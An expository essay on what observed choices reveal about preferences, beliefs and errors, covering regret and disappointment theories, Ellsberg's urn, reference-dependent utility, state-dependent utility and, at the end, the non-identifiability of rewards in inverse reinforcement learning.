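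Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) uses the car buyer to distinguish two kinds of regret. In Loomes and Sugden's theory, regret is part of the outcome for someone who chose before knowing how things would turn out. The car buyer regrets a decision he could have known was wrong when he made it. It makes sense to include the first kind of regret in a description of what an agent wants to avoid. An observer who accounts for the second kind by giving the radio extra utility turns the buyer's mistake into one of the buyer's goals.

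### Turning a redescription into a theory

Baccelli and Mongin think that none of the three rules addresses the main problems with redescription, because the rules accept each new description as it stands. They object that many descriptions are incomplete, like the one that added regret to a single zero in the Allais table. They also say that a redescription usually saves an axiom only by making it irrelevant to the choices. They compare this to a scientist who responds to a failed test by saying that the conditions for the law weren't met, which may be true but doesn't explain the result. Finally, they object that people who redescribe outcomes often ignore existing theories of the feelings they mention.

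Baccelli and Mongin therefore ask what happens when we develop a redescription into a full theory. For Sen's diner, they use Bossert and Suzumura's model, in which a norm rules out the largest piece of cake. They adapt contraction consistency to apply only to the pieces the norm permits. Suppose every piece permitted on one plate is also permitted on a second. If the diner chooses a piece from the second plate, and the norm permits it on the first, she must choose it from the first too. Her choices don't violate this condition, because the norm forbids the medium piece on the plate of two. Baccelli and Mongin consider the model only a partial success, since the condition doesn't apply to her two choices and so can't explain them. They reach the same verdict on Bossert's model of the guest invited to tea.

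However, the adapted condition does apply to other choices. Suppose the host replaces the large piece on the plate of three with an extra-large one. The norm still permits the small and medium pieces, so the diner would violate the condition if she now took the small piece instead of the medium one. A redescription can therefore be trivial for the choices that prompted it and still rule out other choices.

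For the Allais choices, Baccelli and Mongin argue that neither regret nor disappointment passes their test, for the reasons discussed earlier. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) at least answers the complaint that redescriptions ignore existing theory, by applying the independence axiom to enlarged outcomes and using a utility function named after Bell. Its example is a common ratio version of the problem, in which people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. These choices violate independence over money but satisfy it over the enlarged outcomes, and the theory produces them for a wide range of parameter values.

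### Ellsberg's urn

The redescription Baccelli and Mongin like best changes the states of the world as well as the outcomes. They use a small version of Ellsberg's urn, with one red ball and two others that may each be black or yellow. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in what both bets pay if the ball is yellow.

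The usual list of states gives only the colour of the ball drawn. It leaves out something else the agent doesn't know, which is how many balls of each colour the urn contains. To separate the two, number the red ball 1 and the others 2 and 3. A state now consists of the colours of balls 2 and 3, together with the number drawn. If each number is equally likely, the bets have these chances of winning:

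| Colours of balls 2 and 3 | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One black, one yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The finer states don't remove the violation on their own. Baccelli and Mongin combine them with second-order expected utility, a theory several economists developed in the 2000s. The agent works out a bet's expected utility for each possible set of colours. She then transforms each result with a function that flattens as it rises, and averages the transformed values across the sets of colours.

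Suppose that winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, that the transformation is a square root, and that balls 2 and 3 are each equally likely to be black or yellow, independently of one another. The middle row then has a probability of one half and the other two have a probability of one quarter each. Betting on red is worth √(1/3) ≈ 0.577, because its chance of winning never varies. Betting on black is worth

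¼√(2/3) + ½√(1/3) + ¼√0 ≈ 0.493.

By the same method, "red or yellow" is worth about 0.803 and "black or yellow" about 0.816. The agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices, even though the outcomes are still just sums of money.

The square root applied earlier to the chances of a prize also explained these choices, but it made the agent favour ordinary risks. That doesn't happen here, because she applies the square root to the expected utility of every option, including sure sums. When she knows the odds, she ranks options exactly as expected utility does, so this theory can't explain the Allais choices.

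Baccelli and Mongin approve of this solution because Ellsberg's choices follow from a developed theory that departs only slightly from Savage's. The sure-thing principle holds for each source of uncertainty separately, though it fails when we consider both together. But the principle doesn't let us derive the second choice from the first. An agent whose transformation flattened at low values and steepened at high ones could bet on red over black and then on "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". The theory gives Ellsberg's pattern only because we choose a suitable transformation.

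The earlier calculations showed that disappointment explains the Allais choices in much the same way, provided the agent's dislike of falling short has a suitable strength. If this kind of explanation is acceptable for Ellsberg's urn, Baccelli and Mongin judge the appeal to disappointment too harshly.

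## How can a theory with enlarged outcomes still be tested?

Even a well-developed theory of what people value besides money needs evidence that could contradict it. The simplest way to get that evidence is to add to the description of each outcome only features that the observer can see and control, such as how much money someone else receives.

### Dividing money with a stranger

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. Each student made eight or eleven such divisions, and the experimenters paid out one of them. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points to whoever received it, and a point was worth 10 cents. The token values changed from one problem to the next, which changed the price of giving. A point for the partner cost the student three or four points in some problems and a third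 or a quarter of a point in others.

The enlarged outcome here is a pair of payoffs, one for each person. Many pairs are available in more than one problem, so a student's choices can conflict. Suppose she has 75 tokens, each worth 2 points to her or 1 to her partner, and gives them all away, leaving her with 0 points and her partner with 75. In a second problem, the values are swapped and she keeps everything, so she gets 75 and her partner gets 0. But in the first problem she could have had 76 for herself and 37 for her partner, which is better for both than 75 and 0. In the second, she could have had 37 for herself and 76 for her partner, which is better for both than 0 and 75. Like the fruit shopper, she violates GARP, and no utility function that rises with both payoffs fits her choices.

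Only 40 of the 176 students behaved as if they cared about nothing but their own money. When the observer counts both people's payoffs, 158 students satisfied GARP exactly, and another 14 would have done so with tiny changes to their choices. Only three scored below 0.95 on Afriat's index. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random failed it when given eight problems, and 95% did when given eleven.

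Besides the 40 students who were perfectly selfish, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever got more points for them. Andreoni and Miller sorted the rest into groups and fitted a utility function to each group, then used all the functions to predict behaviour in other games. For a prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier, the predicted cooperation rate was between 6% and 22%, and the actual rate was 20%. Later experimenters have used a graphical interface to collect many more choices from each person, so they can fit a separate utility function to each individual.

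The test still assumes that more money for either person is better. To check this, Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students fixed divisions of tokens and let them choose what each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens whose partner had 130 could take $1 and leave the partner $13, or reduce both payoffs by choosing a lower token value. Eight students lowered the value at least once, mostly when the partner was ahead. For four of these eight, a utility function with diminishing returns fitted their choices, but it did not always rise with the partner's payoff. No such function fitted the other four students' choices.

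A pair of payoffs may also leave out something that stayed the same throughout the experiment. When the price of giving was one point, the students gave away about 23% of the money. Andreoni and Miller mention two experiments with stricter anonymity in which people gave only 9% and 15%. Some of the giving may therefore depend on who can find out about it. Students who wanted to impress the experimenter could still satisfy GARP because the audience was the same in every problem, so the observer would have to change the audience to discover the missing feature.

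### Expectations as part of the outcome

An observer can see what someone receives, but not what she expected to receive. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin therefore restrict how expectations affect utility. In Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, the agent gets ordinary utility from what she consumes, plus a gain or loss from comparing it with what she expected. For gambles on money, their formula is

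v(p | r) = Σᵢ pᵢ u(xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ rⱼ μ(u(xᵢ) − u(xⱼ)),

where p is the gamble she takes, r is the gamble she expected to take, and μ usually gives losses more weight than gains.

If the observer may choose the reference point r freely, the theory can fit any record of choices and so cannot be tested. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, proves this for a general utility function v. As with menu labels, the observer can always assume that the agent expected what she picked and values only what she expected. For purchases, Blow and Crawford (2024) conclude that such theories can fit virtually any data unless the observer can model the reference point and assume constant sensitivity to gains and losses.

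Kőszegi and Rabin close this gap by requiring the agent's expectations to be correct. She can expect to choose an option only if she would choose it once she expected to. They call such an option a personal equilibrium. If several options qualify, the preferred personal equilibrium is the one that gives her the highest utility when she expects it.

Freeman gives an example in which each dollar is worth the same to the agent and losses count three times as much as gains. Her options are $1,000 for certain, an even chance of $2,900 or nothing (the coin toss), and a gamble that pays nothing with probability ½, $2,000 with probability ¼ and $4,100 with probability ¼ (the mixed gamble). The formula gives these values:

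| What she expected | $1,000 | Coin toss | Mixed gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Coin toss | −1,350 | 0 | −75 |
| Mixed gamble | −1,575 | −450 | −262.5 |

If only the first two options are available, she can plan on either and stick to it. She plans on the $1,000, because 1,000 is better than 0. If the mixed gamble is also available, she can't stick to a plan to take the $1,000, because expecting it would make her switch to the mixed gamble for 1,050. The coin toss is the better of the two plans she could keep, so she takes it, which violates contraction consistency.

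Requiring expectations to be correct does little by itself to restrict choices. In *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) work out what the theory implies for choices without risk. Freeman states their result for personal equilibrium, without requiring the agent to pick the best one. Choices fit this version if and only if we can compare every pair of options so that the agent picks from each menu exactly those that no other option beats. The comparisons need not be transitive, so she may prefer x to y and y to z, yet be indifferent between x and z. Someone with no expectations who can't tell x from z could make the same choices. The theory still requires contraction consistency, so it rules out some choices, but an observer who sees only which options she picks has no reason to mention expectations.

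Preferred personal equilibrium allows more choice patterns than this, but it also excludes some common ones. Suppose a shopper picks camera x over y and x over z, but picks y when all three are available. Her first two choices show that if she expected x, she wouldn't switch to y or z, so she could also plan on x when all three are available. Her last choice shows that she could have planned on y when the only alternative was x. Since she picked x over y, x must be the better plan, and she should pick it from the full menu too. Experimenters often find that adding z makes people switch to y. The theory can't explain this switch, which is called the attraction effect or the compromise effect, depending on how z compares with x and y.

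The formula rules out more choices than preferred personal equilibrium does with an unrestricted v. With an unrestricted v, the theory could explain Sen's diner, who switched from the small piece of cake to the medium one when a large one was added. We would only have to suppose that expecting the small piece makes the large one irresistible. But if the options are certain and μ is linear over gains and linear over losses, Kőszegi and Rabin's agent maximises her ordinary utility. If that utility depends only on the size of the piece, the theory can't explain the diner's switch.

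### When expectations look like an attitude to risk

Kőszegi and Rabin's later choice-acclimating version applies to people who commit themselves long before they learn the result. Their expectations adjust to the choice before the result arrives, so a gamble p is worth v(p | p). Suppose each pound is worth the same to a woman and losses count twice as much as gains. An even chance of £100 or nothing has an average payoff of £50. A quarter of the time she wins £100 and compares it with getting nothing, which adds £100. Another quarter of the time she gets nothing and compares it with winning £100, which subtracts £200. The gamble is therefore worth £50 + £25 − £50 = £25 to her.

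This is also the average of the worse of two independent draws from the gamble, since both draws pay £100 a quarter of the time. More generally, a chance p of a prize is worth p² times the prize. She therefore chooses among gambles exactly as Buchak's agent with the risk function r(p) = p² does. An observer who sees only her choices among gambles can't tell whether she hates falling short of her expectations or gives extra weight to bad results.

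Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) prove in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* that the choice-acclimating version is exactly the overlap of two older theories, rank-dependent utility and quadratic utility, if gains and losses are linear and the agent always prefers plainly better gambles. Rank-dependent utility uses weights like Buchak's. In quadratic utility, a gamble's value is an average over pairs of its possible payoffs, as it is with the two draws.

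An observer can still refute the theory, because the overlap is small. If losses count 1 + λ times as much as gains, the risk function has to be p − λp(1 − p), so λ fixes the whole curve. Someone who values each pound equally and values an even chance of £100 at £40 must have a λ of 0.4, and so must value a 25% chance of £100 at £17.50.

The gambler who hated payoffs below the average gave these same two answers, so the observer needs a gamble with three payoffs to separate the theories. If £0, £50 and £100 are equally likely, the gambler falls £50 short of the £50 average a third of the time, which lowers the gamble's value to about £43.30. Kőszegi and Rabin's agent compares every payoff with every other, and values the gamble at about £41.10. Masatlioglu and Raymond find that, across all gambles, Kőszegi and Rabin's theory agrees with other theories of reference points only when it reduces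 to expected utility.

The evidence for expectations as reference points is mixed. Smith (2019) gave people a lottery before measuring how much they valued a commodity, and found that the lottery had no effect. Blow and Crawford (2026) reanalysed Henry Farber's data on the working hours of cabdrivers, whom earlier researchers had modelled as having targets for income and hours. Blow and Crawford dropped some of Kőszegi and Rabin's assumptions about functional form, which they think matter in practice, and compared the resulting theory with a similarly flexible version of the standard one. Neither theory was clearly better for the drivers as a whole, but the one with reference points predicted a significant fraction of them better.

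### Choosing between menus

The observer can also ask an agent which menu she would like to choose from. This can reveal kinds of regret that never affect what she picks.

Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, imagines a diner reserving a table. One restaurant serves only beef, another only chicken, and a third serves both. She must order before she knows what she will feel like eating, and two moods are equally likely:

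| Dish | Utility in first mood | Utility in second mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

She loses K for every unit by which her dish turns out worse than the best on the menu. At the third restaurant, beef leaves her 2 short in the second mood, so it is worth 3 − K on average. Chicken leaves her 3 short in the first mood, so it is worth 2.5 − 1.5K. She therefore orders beef whatever K is. Loomes and Sugden's theory reduces to expected utility when regret is proportional to what was missed, as hers is, so her orders can't reveal her regret. We can detect it from which restaurant she reserves, because the one that serves only beef is worth 3 to her and the one that serves both is worth 3 − K.

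Sarver's main axiom, dominance, says that if an agent likes being committed to p at least as much as being committed to q, then adding q to a menu that already contains p never makes the menu better. In the standard theory, adding q would make no difference, because she would never need to pick it. In Sarver's theory, adding q can make the menu worse, because q may turn out to have been the better choice. He proves that preferences over menus of lotteries fit his formula if and only if they satisfy dominance, a version of independence, a continuity condition and the requirement that the agent can rank all menus consistently.

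A diner who will know her mood before she orders should prefer the restaurant with both dishes, because she can then have whichever she likes better. Dominance rules out this preference if she knows she must order before she learns her mood. Many people still want the longer menu in that case, and the theory is wrong about them.

A preference for the shorter menu is weaker evidence of regret, because people may have other reasons for it. Someone who prefers to eat salad may avoid a restaurant that also serves chips because resisting them takes effort. In the simplest theory of temptation (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001), combining two menus never produces one that is worse than both, but with regret it can. If K is 0.6, the restaurant with both dishes is worth 2.4, which is less than beef alone or chicken alone. But people may also prefer a short menu because they infer something about the options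 from it, or because a long one takes more effort to think about. *Choosing to Have Less Choice* (Salgado, 2006) tested both explanations in the laboratory and found strong support for them.

The size of K also cannot be determined from how a diner ranks menus. Suppose a second diner has an even chance of being in an average mood, in which beef is worth 3 and chicken 2.5, and otherwise has the same two moods as the first. She has something to regret half as often, so if her K is twice as large, the two diners rank every menu alike. In Sarver's model, the same ranking could therefore come from an agent who is very unsure of her tastes and regrets mistakes mildly, or from one who is fairly sure of them and regrets mistakes a lot.

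*Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) shows that choices of a default option can reveal the same calculation without a choice between menus. In this theory, people don't expect to regret taking the default. Suppose staying at home is worth 2.6 to the first diner and her K is 0.5. She goes out if beef is the only dish, because it is worth 3, but stays at home if chicken is also available, because beef is then worth only 2.5.

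### Justifying a choice already made

People may also change what they say they want to defend an earlier choice. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, use an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, and a snowstorm hits on the day of the game. He drives there anyway, although he would have stayed home if the ticket had been free.

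Suppose the game is worth $180 to Bob and driving through the storm costs him the equivalent of $200. Going leaves him at 180 − 200 − 100 = −120, and staying at home leaves him at −100. In the theory, he also gets to choose a rationale, which is a set of preferences he could plausibly have. He then maximises

The formula multiplies the agent's actual utility by (1 − γ), then subtracts γ times how far he falls short of the best he could have done, judged by the rationale.

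If he stays at home, no rationale justifies buying the ticket, so he falls at least 100 short and his total is −100. If he goes, he can tell himself that the game is worth $300. Buying the ticket and going is then as good as never having bought it, so the shortfall is zero and his total is −120(1 − γ). He goes if γ is above 1/6. An observer who saw only his choice on the day would conclude that the game was worth more than $200 to him.

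The theory makes different predictions for similar cases. If Bob gets the ticket free but loses $100 on an unexpectedly high utility bill, he has no decision to defend, so he should stay at home. If he paid $100 for a financial option and using it would now cost him another $20, he should leave it unused, because no reasonable preferences make losing more money look better.

The observer can also infer the rationales from choices. He varies what Bob could have done earlier and keeps the later options the same, so any change in Bob's later choice must come from his wish to justify the earlier one. Eyster and colleagues consider problems in which Bob picks a menu of lotteries, learns the state of the world, and then picks a lottery from the menu. They prove that his choices in all such problems determine both his actual utility and his rationales, essentially up to scale and zero point. But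 the theory predicts nothing new if Bob can adopt the rationale that nothing matters, because he can then justify any earlier choice without changing his behaviour. Eyster and colleagues also suggest that experimenters avoid coin tosses and dice, since people are less likely to feel that they should have foreseen the result.

### Feelings and beliefs

In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed psychological expected utility, in which outcomes include feelings such as anxiety about the future. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having an untreatable disease whose symptoms will appear in a year. While she waits, dread lowers her utility by 3 if she thinks the odds are even, by 10 if she knows she is ill, and by nothing if she knows she is well. A free test would raise her expected loss from dread from 3 to 5, so she refuses it. An observer who counted only her health would expect her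 to be indifferent, because the test can't change it.

Her choices don't tell him how much she suffers while she waits. Compare her with a second patient:

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Dread at even odds | 3 | 8 |
| Dread if she knows she is ill | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of the illness itself | 100 | 90 |
| Average total without the test | 53 | 53 |
| Average total with the test | 55 | 55 |

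If the second patient's extra dread is always 10 times the probability that she is ill, it has the same effect on her choices as making the illness worse by 10. The two patients will agree about every test, however accurate, and about every treatment that changes the odds. The observer could learn more by asking them how anxious they feel.

In psychological game theory, a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as on everyone's actions. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, apply this theory to a job-seeker who asks an agency for more time to consider its offer. If the agency refuses, he must accept or reject the job without knowing whether he could get a better one. Suppose the agency's job is worth 3. If he rejects it, he has an 80% chance of getting a better job worth 4, and otherwise gets nothing. His utility falls by 1 for each unit he believes he missed.

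| | Will learn whether the better job was available | Won't learn this if he takes the agency's job |
|---|---|---|
| Take the agency's job | 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 |
| Turn it down | 3.2 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 | 2.6 |

In the second column, if he takes the job, he believes that he would have got 3.2 on average by turning it down, so he feels that he missed only 0.2. He therefore takes the job if he will never find out what he would have got, and turns it down if he will. The agency would most like him to take the job at once, but would rather give him more time than have him refuse. It therefore grants the extension if he will find out and denies it if he won't.

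Ordinary game theory predicts the same behaviour whether or not players will find out what they missed, because what they learn after the game can't affect their payoffs. If outcomes include regret, even proportional regret can affect a player's decision when he won't always learn the result, although it wouldn't if he always did. This theory also explains why people in feedback experiments chose differently when they expected to find out what they had missed. An observer can test it by varying what people will learn, without asking anyone about regret.

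### Are choices enough?

In their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer argue that only choices can confirm or refute an economic theory. They argue that more choices can decide between two theories that predict different choices, but an economist has no reason to care which is true if both predict the same ones. As the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) explains, they object to using psychology or neuroscience to test economic theories, or to replace preference with something like happiness when judging how well off people are, but they don't object to economists getting ideas from those fields.

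The first half of this argument is persuasive, and it applies to Sarver's two diners. They rank every menu alike, but we could offer each a way to learn her mood before she chooses between the two dishes. If the first diner's K is 0.5 and the second's is 1, each values the menu with both dishes at 2.5 without this information. With it, neither has anything to regret, and the menu's value rises to 4 for the first diner and 3.5 for the second. The first should therefore give up more for the information, so an observer can tell the diners apart without asking how they feel.

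The second half works only if the observer wants to predict choices. The two patients would make the same choices about their health, but a hospital deciding whether to offer counselling during the wait would want to know that one of them is far more anxious. The hospital could see which of them signs up, but signing up would also depend on whether they expected counselling to work.

Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, and that it has content that no choice procedure could reveal. Andreoni and Miller's experiment shows how hard such evidence is to avoid. An observer must assume that the students understood the instructions and believed the partner was real before treating them as choosing between pairs of payoffs. How they divided their tokens can't fully establish this.

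People's sincere reports of their motives can also mislead. If the observer asks Bob why he drove through a snowstorm, Bob may answer that he loves basketball. According to Eyster and colleagues' theory, he may have adopted that enthusiasm to justify buying the ticket. His answer would then agree with his behaviour, and both would exaggerate how much the game is worth to him. The observer would learn more from what Bob does when the ticket is free.

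## Can choices separate what an agent wants from what it believes and where it errs?

Even an observer with the right list of outcomes may be unable to separate what an agent wants from what she believes. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money, and she is indifferent between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if it doesn't. She may think rain has a probability of 1/2, or she may think it has a probability of 1/3 and value each pound twice as much in the rain because she will want a taxi. The lower probability and the higher value cancel out, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

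Offering her more bets doesn't help. Let pᵢ be her probability for state i, and uᵢ(x) the utility of receiving x in that state. Choose any positive number cᵢ for each state, multiply the utilities there by cᵢ and divide the probability by cᵢ. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide each of them by their total, K. The expected utility of a bet that pays xᵢ in state i is then

Σ (pᵢ / cᵢK) × cᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) = (1/K) Σ pᵢuᵢ(xᵢ).

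The value of every bet changes by the same factor, so she ranks the bets as before. In the rain example, probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 become 1/4 and 1/2. These add up to 3/4, so dividing each by 3/4 gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. With suitable factors, the observer can attribute to her any probabilities that are above zero for every possible state.

Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities because it uses a utility function that is the same in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that more than one such function can fit the same choices, depending on what the observer counts as the same prize. In a simplified version of their two-currency example, a dollar buys 100 yen if it rains and 150 yen if it doesn't, and the agent is indifferent between $1 if it rains and $1 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth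 the same to her in both states, her probability of rain is 1/2. But she can exchange the money, so she must also be indifferent between 100 yen if it rains and 150 yen if it doesn't. If a yen is worth the same to her in both states, her probability of rain is 0.6, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150.

### The man whose wife is ill

Aumann raised the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) with the example of a man whose wife must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. His life would be much poorer without her. Baccelli, in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), supposes that the husband is a surgeon, so his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances before she agrees to the operation. She asks a decision theorist to infer this from his bets.

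Baccelli considers four ways the husband might react to her death. In each case, £x has a utility of x if she lives.

| If she dies | Utility of £x if she dies | What the observer infers from his bets |
|---|---|---|
| He enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | Her chance of living is 2/3, when he thinks it is 1/2 |
| Nothing matters to him | The same for every x | She is certain to live |
| He becomes more cautious | √x | The likelier event depends on the size of the prize |
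| He renounces money | −x | Her death is less likely than something impossible |

Suppose the cautious husband thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die. For a prize of £100, he would rather bet that she lives and that a one-in-five draw succeeds than bet that she dies, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. For a prize of £9, he would rather bet that she dies, because 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × √9.

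The cautious husband and the one who renounces money violate Savage's axioms, so the observer can tell that something is wrong. The other two satisfy every axiom, so he has no such sign when he gives the wife too high an estimate of her chances. She may then agree to an operation she would otherwise have refused.

Savage replied by redescribing the outcomes, so that the husband receives "£50 and my wife is alive" or "£50 and my wife is dead" rather than simply £50. Like the redescriptions that added regret, this one requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that produces "£50 and my wife is alive" even when the operation fails. Savage accepted this, and wrote that he could imagine the wife dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health.

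Baccelli also objects that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Economists who study health insurance have good reason to ask whether illness changes what money is worth to people, and a theory of choice should leave that question open.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler suggested asking the husband about imaginary lotteries that specify the odds of his wife's survival. For example, if he supposes that her chances are even and is indifferent between £50 if she lives and £100 if she dies, a pound must be worth half as much to him if she dies, because the question has fixed the probabilities. The observer then offers him the same two prizes on the real operation. If he is again indifferent, he must think her chances are even.

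None of these lotteries is impossible in the way Savage's acts are. The method can also reveal that a husband refuses to bet on his wife's death because nothing would matter to him then, though it can't show how likely he thinks her death is. But the observer has to rely on what the husband says he would prefer. The full theory also requires him to compare lotteries with different odds of survival, and nobody ever has to choose which of two beliefs to hold. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

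### Actions that change the odds

The economist Jacques Drèze hoped to solve the problem with choices alone, by using people's influence over some of the events they bet on. An archer who will win $100 if he misses the target can miss on purpose. This influence makes his bets a poor guide to how good he thinks his aim is, but it can also prevent the observer from rescaling the archer's utilities and probabilities.

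Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of a manager who can recommend a colleague's employee for promotion or advise against it. Her advice can set the chance of promotion anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose a pound is worth the same to her whether or not the employee is promoted. If she takes a bet that pays £28 when the employee is not promoted, she will advise against promotion, which makes the bet worth 3/4 × £28 = £21. She therefore prefers the bet to a sure £20.

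Suppose the observer doubles the value of money when the employee wins promotion, and rescales the probabilities as before. The probability of promotion then ranges from 1/7 to 3/5 instead of from 1/4 to 3/4. The bet is worth 6/7 × 28 = 24. But by helping the employee, she can raise the value of the sure £20 to 3/5 × 40 + 2/5 × 20 = 32, so she should take the £20. The two descriptions predict different choices because the rescaling factor K now depends on what she does.

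This method doesn't always work. In another of Baccelli's examples, the agent can change the probabilities of all three states, but the first and third are always equally likely. The observer can double the utilities in the first state and halve its probability, then multiply the utilities in the third state by 2/3 and its probability by 3/2. The probabilities still add up to 1 whatever the agent does, so none of her choices change, even though the third state is now three times as likely as the first.

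The probabilities are identified only if the agent can produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. This is a stronger condition than Drèze's, who had claimed it was necessary and sufficient that the agent believes she can influence every state. The agent in this example has that influence, yet her probabilities are not identified, so Drèze's claim is wrong.

Karni later developed a version in which the observer sees the actions as well as the bets. Baccelli objects that both versions recover only what the agent believes will happen if she takes certain actions. People who consult an expert usually want to know what she believes apart from her own influence on the outcome. And if the husband is in the waiting room, he can't affect the operation.

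An observer who only wants to predict an agent's bets needs just the product of her probability and utility in each state. He has to separate the two if he wants to use her beliefs himself, or to act for her when he knows the odds better than she does.

### When the agent may be making mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses well given her wants and beliefs. Without this assumption, even more explanations fit the same choices. Suppose a man eats crisps every evening. He may want crisps, or he may want to stay healthy but give in to temptation. He may also want nothing at all and eat them out of habit, or hate crisps and always do the opposite of what would satisfy him.

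AI researchers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it contains all the agent's skills and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy and so can learn nothing more by watching.

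For any reward function, some planner would produce this policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always behave the same way. The observer therefore can't rule out any account of what the man wants.

This is a problem for a program that is supposed to help him. Buying as many crisps as possible is the best it can do if he loves them and the worst if he hates them. Buying a moderate amount only makes the worst case less bad. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever such a program does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

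### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They then show that some absurd pairs are almost as simple as any pair that fits:

1. Any pair that fits must produce the policy when we apply the planner to the reward function. This step takes very little code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
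2. A little more code turns the policy into an absurd pair. One such pair has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that always follows the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.
3. These pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does is much like the one that fitted the twitching robot. The observer could also make a more worrying error. If he reversed the sign of every reward in the planner and reward function he would consider correct, and made the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it receives, the behaviour would stay the same and the description would be hardly any longer. He therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a man who wants to be healthy from one who wants to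 be ill and constantly fails.

These results depend on the language we write the programs in. Someone could invent a language that represents the correct pair with a single symbol, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Even a short addition can matter, because standard ways of favouring simplicity halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. But a language with equally short commands for maximising and minimising would remove most of the shorter program's advantage.

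Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, arguing that it must contain a great deal of information about human error. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product.

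It would also have to settle questions people disagree about. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers about what was rational in the Allais problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The policy is the same whether the Allais choices are a mistake, which belongs in the planner, or express a dislike of disappointment, which belongs in the reward function.

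This part of the argument is less convincing than the rest. Much human behaviour may be easy to describe because people pursue goals in fairly sensible ways, so the correct pair might be about as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity would give the observer little reason to choose the correct pair.

### What the observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people already share such assumptions, and they hope that a few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

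Researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often, and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the usual formula, the odds of choosing a over b are e raised to the power u(a) − u(b). If a woman chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, tea is worth about 1 unit more to her than coffee. Under this assumption, an observer can reject the opposite reward function, because it would mean she usually makes the worse choice.

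But the formula treats errors as random. If the man eats crisps every evening because he always gives in to temptation, the observer will conclude that he values them enormously. Owain Evans and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake by inferring people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This works only if the observer has included the right biases.

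Even an observer who knows the planner may not be able to identify the reward function. Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), work out which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of behavioural data unchanged. Suppose a walker receives a reward of 10 when he gets home. If we add 3 whenever he steps onto a bridge and subtract 3 whenever he steps off it, every route home has the same total reward as before, so his route can't show whether he likes reaching the bridge.

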